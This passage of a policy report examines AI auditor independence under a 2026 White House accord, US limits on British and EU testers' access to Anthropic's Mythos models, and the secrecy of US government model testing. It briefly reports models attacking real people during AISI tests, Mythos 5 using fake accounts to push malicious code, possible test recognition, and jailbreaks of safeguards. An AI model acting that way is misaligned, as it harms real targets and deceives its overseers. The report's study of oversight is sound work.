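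Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate conclusion at any level can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. This would also affect the auditor's independence, because a developer that needs frequent renewals gives its auditor more regular income and therefore more to lose.

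### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Six companies will soon test these arrangements on a large scale. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

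Anthropic began working with outside evaluators before anyone set these dates. The table compares what Anthropic has announced with what all six companies have agreed to.

| Question | All six companies | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Each company hires its own | Anthropic engaged METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| What counts as independent? | The Accord has no definition | No equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it |
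| What may the auditor see? | None of the dated commitments covers this | METR has employee-like access |
| Who reads the results? | The company's board | METR will publish the results of its risk assessments |

The company therefore controls the selection of its auditor. Desai points out that the Accord also fails to define who is qualified to audit or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might give a team of specialists months of access to its systems, while the other might pay a general consultancy to confirm that certain policies exist.

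A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for its controls, so an auditor that starts on time may have no finished standards to audit against. The standards will also be the company's own. If the auditor checks only whether the company has met them, a company with low standards will pass more easily than one with high standards. Brundage and colleagues would avoid this by having auditors also compare the company's practice with regulations and the industry's best practice.

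Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. The first board committees may well meet before they have an audit report.

IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described several layers of oversight, including internal risk reviews, outside auditors and boards that independently review the auditors' reports. Board review has some value, because a warning that goes straight to the directors doesn't depend on the managers who want to launch the product, and a director who has read it can't later claim not to have known about it. But directors serve the company, and none of the dated commitments would require a board to tell a regulator or the public if it received an alarming report and approved a launch anyway.

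Anthropic's arrangement is better on most of these points, especially publication, but Anthropic wrote the test for independence and decides who passes it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's record of published criticism is a good sign, but it isn't evidence about whichever auditor a less willing developer hired.

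Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start". Because it is voluntary, its effect will depend partly on what the companies choose to disclose about their auditors. They could publish the engagement terms in January without revealing secrets about their models.

### The comparison with company-paid audits in finance

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that companies routinely pay for their own financial audits. They can argue that payment by the client does limited harm if someone licenses the auditors, inspects their work and can bar those who do it badly, because an auditor who goes easy on a client then risks losing its whole business. Desai adds that the assurance profession has spent decades building standards for competence, independence and quality control in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy.

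The reply is a good reason not to dismiss every audit a developer has paid for. But it depends on the licensing and inspection, and AI auditing has little of either.

The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard, AEF-1, on independence, access and transparency. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, produced a best-practice document that calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. But the Accord does not define independence, so it does not hold its auditors to AEF-1 or any other standard.

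Accreditation exists for related work. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. She also describes a joint offering from AIUC and the accountancy body AICPA that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These services could help an auditor check whether a company follows its own procedures. Judging whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon takes different skills, and Desai says neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

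Legislators have started to require audits before there are enough auditors. Illinois passed a law that mandates an AI safety audit, and *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in CPA Practice Advisor, objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. A legal duty would stop developers from choosing to go without an audit, but if few auditors are available, it may also push companies towards whoever is willing to sign.

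Inspection of the auditors is the largest gap. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialisms. Until such bodies exist, they want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are.

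Many of the people who call for such rules would gain from them. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions helped write the proposal. Desai discloses that her firm sells the services she discusses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary calling for rules for the Accord's auditors, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Established firms would welcome that, and they might also welcome licences too expensive for a small university group. The argument about undercutting is still sound, because a developer has little reason to pay for a careful audit if customers can't tell it from a careless one.

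An inspectorate could start work before researchers agree on how to measure dangerous abilities. It could check an auditor's working papers to see which documents the auditor asked for, which ones the developer refused, whether anyone ran the tests in the report, and what changed between the first draft and the published text. Brundage and colleagues' proposals would give the inspectorate the power to act on what it found, but the six companies' auditors are due to start work without an inspectorate.

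## A home government that decides which foreign overseers may test

A developer willing to show a model to a foreign overseer may still withhold it because its own government objects. The US government restricted foreign access twice in 2026, through export controls in June and, reportedly, through an informal request about AISI in September. Both restrictions ended within weeks, and the government did not address either one to the foreign bodies that lost access.

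The disputes centred on Mythos, a family of Anthropic models that are exceptionally good at finding software flaws. That skill can help defenders repair systems or attackers break into them, so Anthropic has shared Mythos only with users it has vetted.

### Three uses for one model

Press coverage often treated "access to Mythos" as a single thing, although the bodies that wanted it had different plans for it.

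| Kind of access | What the holder does with the model | Who sought it |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Searches its own systems for flaws and repairs them | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA; banks and infrastructure companies |
| Risk assessment | Tests the model itself, preferably before release and with fewer safeguards | AISI; to some extent the European Commission |
| Commercial | Uses the model for ordinary work or builds products on it | Anthropic's customers worldwide |

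A contract can allow one use of a model and forbid another. Techzine reported that Anthropic first shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme whose participants may use the model only for defence. A bank in the programme can use it to search its own payment software for security holes. But an overseer that tries to defeat the model's safeguards, or watches what the model does when left alone on a network, is studying the model, not using it for defence, and a strict reading of the rule could forbid that work.

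AISI sought access to assess risk. The EU's aims were less clear. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said access could help authorities understand the risks of increasingly capable models, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. But the access would go to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, and Anthropic explicitly limited the agency to defensive use (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). So even a prompt agreement would not have given the EU the kind of access AISI had.

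### The EU's wait for Mythos

When Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April, most recipients were American, including government agencies, companies and several banks. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Britain's AISI could also test it. The European Commission asked for access, but Anthropic reportedly said that Washington had to approve access for foreign governments. If so, Washington had approved it for Britain but not for the EU.

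Pressure grew in May, when thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were unprepared for AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing because of the short notice (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). In the same month, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its technology.

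Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May. Over the following weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On the record, Regnier welcomed the development, but an ENISA official said the agency did not yet have active access.

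Some of the remaining obstacles were on the European side. A source told Agence Europe that the EU still had to set up a framework for using the model securely. Heise online, citing the Financial Times, reported that the two sides were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. Worrying about that access is reasonable, because an agency that searches its own systems with a model on an American company's servers has to reveal something about those systems to the company.

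### The export controls of June

On 12 June, before the two sides had settled these terms, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a publicly available version of the same model with stronger safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

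A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* points out, so the fullest public account of its reasons came from the company it restricted. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they had given it only verbal evidence of this. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, considered it narrow and said other public models could do the same things.

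According to Anthropic, the order made no exception for overseers. AISI had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the ban applied to its foreign staff as it did to any foreign customer.

In a letter dated 26 June, the Commerce Department first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later, the department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers around the world regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. The Commission said the same day that the access Anthropic had offered had not materialised.

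ENISA had to wait until September for Mythos 5. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed on the record that the agency had the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was about 101 days after the offer. The export controls were in force for only 18 of those days, so the formal order accounts for less than a fifth of the delay.

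Published information doesn't show how much of the rest was due to European security arrangements, Anthropic's terms or American reluctance. There is some evidence of American reluctance. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, based on two anonymous sources, that the US government had begun to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. The White House called participation voluntary. If CNBC's sources are right, ENISA could have needed American consent even with no export control in force.

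The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. The Next Web gives five months, counting from the first announcement of Mythos in April. But Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not release Mythos 5, the model ENISA eventually received, to selected partners until June. Three months is the fairer figure for that model, but in that time Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency was testing.

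ENISA gained access through a voluntary programme, so it is doubtful that this was one of the first examples of the AI Act at work, as The Next Web presented it. The AI Office has legal powers over such models and could use them from 2 August, which may have encouraged Anthropic to settle. The Commission has not said whether this was a factor.

### OpenAI's quicker route to Brussels

ENISA got access to OpenAI's models much more easily than to Anthropic's. It had GPT-5.6-Cyber before it had any version of Mythos, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, and it had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

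OpenAI was subject to the same government. In June the Trump administration had asked it to limit the release of its next model, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach to releases. American policy in 2026 therefore did not completely bar European access, and some of the difference must come from Anthropic's own choices or from the government's view of Mythos in particular.

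The comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should. ENISA received GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI had released it, when refusing would have protected very little. Mythos 5 was never on general sale, so giving it to ENISA was a larger concession.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. They are one model in two configurations, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

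Anthropic's announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had also partnered with the government to develop the programme for life scientists, one of two that vet Mythos users. So there were public signs of a government role from the start, but no statement that the government had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI. Anthropic did not explain the exclusion (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026)).

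People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times of concern in Whitehall and inside AISI, according to eWeek. Officials spoke privately of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to Kelly. The government had little to gain from a public quarrel if it hoped to test the next model, and the Cabinet Office said publicly only that AISI continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

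A possible explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The report is better supported than most anonymous stories, because a senior administration official defended the request to Politico and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, as Stan recounts. But both officials were anonymous, Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and nobody published the request. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

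It is less certain that the request caused the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did and calls the request an order. Politico more cautiously described it as a request and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it so far.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which came only two days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. If the White House had already made its request to both companies, either American testers had finished with Astra by then or OpenAI had not complied. ONCD may also have approached the companies at different times. The public evidence is consistent with all three explanations.

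The request reportedly covered more than Mythos. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get access to test the companies' new models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico published its story two days later, when it was already too late to test these three before release.

### The reversal in October

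The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times carried. The British side confirmed the change the next day. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said AISI would keep its access to models before release and that he was "very confident" it could test the latest ones (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). When a reporter pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

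Nobody has published the terms. Butcher's summary of the Telegraph story lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models AISI could test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. It is also unclear whether American testers still test models first. If they do, AISI could receive every model before release, as Narayan promised, but only in the last few days. In February, when no such request was known, AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6.

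AISI has studied newer models than Mythos 5 since the dispute began. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), published in late October, reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models had recognised the test. AISI can test a public model after launch without special permission, so its work on newer models does not prove that the reversal worked.

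The system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's next release in the family, includes an assessment by METR, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November. A pre-release test by AISI as well would show what a minister's confidence cannot, that Anthropic had acted on the reversal for the models that started the dispute.

### Does the American reason fit the events?

The senior official's argument for securing American systems first is a serious one for a model like Mythos. Suppose the model can find a hundred flaws in widely used software within a day, and the owners need a month to repair them. Anyone else who gets the model during that month can find the same flaws while they are still open. Each new user also adds an account that a thief could take over. AISI's own record gives some support to the worry. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*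 (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests in July.

But the official's argument and the reported request imply different delays. A request to wait until American officials have tested a model might delay AISI's access by a week or two, whereas a policy of waiting until American systems are secure could delay it by months, because owners of old software are slow to repair it and new models keep finding more flaws. Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations alone looks more like waiting until systems are secure, because if testing had been the only condition, AISI should have received the model once American testers had finished.

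The official also said that US review first is "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's earlier access is consistent with this, because American testers may have gone first each time. They did take part in testing Fable 5's safeguards, alongside AISI. But the earlier cases show that US review can leave time for AISI to test before release. If the policy already applied then, it can't by itself explain why AISI got no access in September.

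AISI and ENISA both got access to GPT-6 Astra quickly, which is harder to reconcile with the security argument. The model has a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, so if American systems needed a head start against any model, they needed one against this one. Officials may have had technical reasons to fear Mythos 5.1 more, but they have not made any public.

The way the restriction ended raises a similar doubt. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited a recent summit King Charles hosted for ministers and technology executives. Neither explanation involves repairs to American systems. Officials may have concluded that AISI had never been much of a risk. That would be a sensible reason to lift the restriction, but it would also mean that the original restriction was broader than necessary.

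AISI probably adds little risk. By September Anthropic had expanded Glasswing to around 200 organisations, including NATO, according to Techzine. One more vetted user is a small addition, particularly one that can test on the developer's servers and doesn't ask for the weights. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. Irving has reason to defend his former employer, but if he is right, the developers' own security deserves more of Washington's attention than a British testing team does.

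Keeping AISI out also harms American security. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April led OpenAI to change its safeguards, which protect people everywhere. Mythos 5.1 may have kept a flaw that AISI would have found, leaving attackers to find it in American systems that used the model. The security argument therefore supports a short, fixed delay for the most dangerous models much better than it supports excluding AISI from a launch.

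### What the overseers lost

The usual objection is that foreign overseers lose early, independent evidence about models that people in their own countries will use. This applies to Fable 5.1, though not strictly to Mythos 5.1, which nobody in Britain could use. Fable 5.1 is the same model behind stronger safeguards, so someone who gets past them reaches abilities that AISI could not measure properly through the public version.

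METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release, and its assessment shows why it matters which overseer gets access. METR (2026) assessed whether the model could automate AI research. It had API access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR was not paid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The assessment was useful on AI research, but it could not replace AISI's cybersecurity tests, and a British minister could not have asked METR to run different tests.

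The US government's own tests cannot fully replace foreign tests either, partly because foreign overseers have no right to see the results. A government may also judge a risk differently when its own companies stand to profit from the model. The later disagreement between AISI and Anthropic about why newer models behaved better illustrates what a second opinion adds. If only Anthropic had studied those models, outsiders would have heard only one explanation and might have accepted it as settled.

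These losses were real but limited. The reversal was reported forty days after Mythos 5.1 launched, and AISI kept its access to models from other companies. But it can't recover the chance to influence the launches in that period. If Kelly's account is right, it missed that chance with Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as well as Mythos 5.1.

ENISA, by contrast, wanted Mythos in order to repair European systems, so each week of delay gave American organisations a longer head start on their European counterparts. The official who wanted American systems secured first and the members of the European Parliament who wanted ENISA to have the model were making the same argument about different territories. More evidence about the model's risks would not settle their dispute over who should get to make repairs first, because both sides already agreed that the model was dangerous in the wrong hands.

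### How a request can close a voluntary channel

AISI had no legal right to access Mythos 5.1 and depended on Anthropic's consent. The White House could therefore block access by persuading Anthropic not to grant it, without overruling AISI or even contacting it. Anthropic could refuse such a request, but refusing would have been risky. It had seen in June that the government could take two of its models away from every customer in the world overnight, and if CNBC's sources are right, it also needed officials' approval for its partner lists.

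The formal June order did far more damage than the September request because it cut off hundreds of millions of people. But it was also much easier to see and contest. It had a date, a stated legal basis and a defined scope, and the government had to lift it before foreign users could return. Anthropic published its objections the day it received the order, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An unpublished request meets that standard even less well, but Anthropic declined to comment in September.

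AISI had no published deadline to cite if American testing took too long, and no statement of reasons to answer, for instance by offering to run its tests on isolated systems. With nothing to appeal against, British officials could only lobby, which worked this time. Britain has a close relationship with Washington and, according to Bloomberg, the best-funded government body that regularly tests advanced models. A smaller country with a newer institute would have less to bargain with.

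Secrecy also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. A developer that was already tired of an overseer might welcome a request to exclude it, and a government that wants to restrict access can let the developer take the blame.

The administration can close the channel again as quietly as it reopened it in October. It didn't have to repeal a rule then, so it wouldn't have to pass one to reverse the decision, and AISI might again learn of the change only when a model failed to arrive. This kind of request works less well against an overseer with legal powers, such as the AI Office, because the developer would have to choose between disappointing one government and breaking another's law.

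Developers could remove some of the uncertainty themselves. In system cards, they already name many of the outside bodies that tested a model. They could also name any regular tester that did not receive the model, and state whether a government had asked the developer to wait. If the system card for Mythos 5.1 had included one sentence on this, AISI, Parliament and the public would have known on 1 September whom to ask for an explanation.

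## US testing results that pass through the White House

US government testers can examine models that AISI has had to wait for, but since June 2026 they have published very little about those models, so disclosure is now the main obstacle for other overseers. Congress, state regulators and the public depend on what the White House chooses to release.

### From voluntary agreements to a classified framework

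CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. In 2024 NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer. Google, Microsoft and xAI later made testing agreements, but in May 2026 Commerce removed its website's description of them without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

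The agreements did not rule out publication. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and AISI published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. When the Department of Commerce set up CAISI in 2025, it assigned the centre to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that might threaten national security. An agency can publish an unclassified result without having it declassified.

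The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 added a second system, built on classified tests. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. The decision rests on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
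2. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners' access, which may come well before the public launch. The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with it. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

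| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps to build the classified tests; its director decides which models count as covered |
| Treasury | Shares the lead on the tests and the framework; sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Shares the lead; helps agencies, states and infrastructure operators to get cyber tools |
| ONCD | Advises, partly on behalf of the White House chief of staff |
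| Commerce | Advises, through the director of NIST |

The order does not mention CAISI, and BGR notes that the May draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. ONCD is also formally only an adviser, but it has had a larger role in practice, since developers send it confidential lists of the customers they want to give early access.

The administration said it had finished the detailed framework by 1 August, but it published neither the text nor the names of the companies taking part. The threshold for a covered model, the tests and the results are also secret.

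### The halt on publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction reportedly came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. On the record, a White House spokeswoman said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

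CAISI kept publishing at first. In July it released the 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared the Chinese model's cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compared another Chinese model to American models it did not name. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the strongest models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

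The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Readers could therefore learn that some of these models were very good at hacking without safeguards, but could not compare the results with any developer's account of its own model.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained in August that CAISI no longer released findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Fear of helping hackers does not explain this reported change. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

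By then the White House had also become involved in running the centre. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to manage CAISI with him, according to a senior Commerce official. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, adds that the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official cited coordination problems.

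On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who remained anonymous to protect current staff. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also said that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump would ensure continued American leadership in AI.

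The accounts of the reporting line support each other, although all rely on unnamed officials. None gives an example of the White House changing a test result, which is what critics fear. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both would help CAISI, whose annual allocation of $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's budget. CAISI was never fully independent, because it already belonged to a department under a member of Trump's cabinet. But an informal reporting line makes interference harder to detect, because an official who asks by telephone for a milder conclusion may leave no written decision to examine.

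### The Protect Democracy case

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, has tried to obtain the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records but exempts some kinds of information. It filed its request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group's page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), lists ONCD, Commerce, the Treasury and the Office of Science and Technology Policy as defendants.

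The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages of records. The records revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories in a joint report that it and the government filed with the court on 15 September.

Despite that agreement, the administration declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. ONCD wrote on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, and that it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index.

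| Protect Democracy asked for | ONCD's index lists | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the framework | A seven-page document dated 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Terms for companies that join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse | Nothing under that description | None |
| Documents that identify the trusted partners | 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in all | 1, 3 and 4 |
| The legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE | A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May | 5 |

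Exemption 1 protects national security secrets, and ONCD warned in its letter of "grave damage" if these became public. Exemption 3 applies when another law protects the information, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and other sensitive business information. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, and the government also used it for presidential communications and legal advice.

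The case for secrecy is strongest for the partners' names, which come from developers' customer lists. A thief who knew which companies had early access to Mythos would know whose accounts to attack. The case is weaker for the framework, because the deliberative privilege normally protects advice given before a decision, and a document dated the day before the framework's deadline looks like the decision itself. The companies taking part also presumably know the terms already. But the government would need only one valid exemption to withhold the text, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

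The record on legal authority is a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. Allen argues that the framework has no legal authority. A purely voluntary arrangement may need little legal authority, but the government needs a better legal basis if it effectively decides which customers a company may serve.

The index describes the 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before release. This official description supports earlier anonymous reports that the government approves developers' partner lists. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, an average of more than two a week. The first came five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so.

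In the documents it examined in early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. If Protect Democracy won completely, it would learn how the government reviews models but not what the reviews found, because none of the four categories covers the findings.

### What Congress has asked for and received

FOIA's exemptions do not authorize the government to withhold information from Congress. But the executive branch applies this rule only to committees acting through their chairs, and treats a request from an individual member much like one from the public. Most of the lawmakers who asked about AI testing in 2026 wrote as individuals or as members of the minority.

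The most direct request for results came in June, after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the department for its technical evaluations, legal authority and review process, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo). Later that month, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in Chinese models had helped businesses avoid them (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026).

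In August, five Democratic senators asked what standards, legal powers and agency roles were behind restrictions on models (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's tests and how a company could challenge a finding. Ten days later, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt on publication.

No substantive reply to any of these letters appears to be public. The clearest evidence of what Commerce sends to Congress is a complaint from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In October she wrote that the department had "failed to produce a single responsive document" and had not formally answered any of her requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) gives 6 November as her deadline for a response.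 Her complaint covers all her requests to Commerce, so it may show a general unwillingness to answer the minority party more than secrecy about AI. A committee could issue a subpoena, but the majority party decides whether it does.

Lawmakers have had more success getting information from the companies. After dozens of members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August about their security lapses, both companies sent some information. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, called the answers inadequate. Congress can use such answers, but the developers choose what goes into them. A separate government test is valuable because it produces information the developers didn't select.

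### States, other agencies and the public

State officials may get a covered model more easily than the government's assessment of it. The executive order directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order gives them no right to the test results, so a state could run a model on a water company's network without knowing what the NSA found when it tested that model.

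State regulators can file FOIA requests, but they face the same exemptions as Protect Democracy. Josh Becker, a California state senator, submitted a declaration supporting the group's request for a preliminary injunction. States can also require information directly from developers, as California did in 2025 with a law on reporting serious safety incidents. But developers can pass on only the federal findings they have received, and the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Budd reads the order as letting the NSA director decide when sharing is appropriate, but the wording is ambiguous and may let the director decide only which models count as covered.

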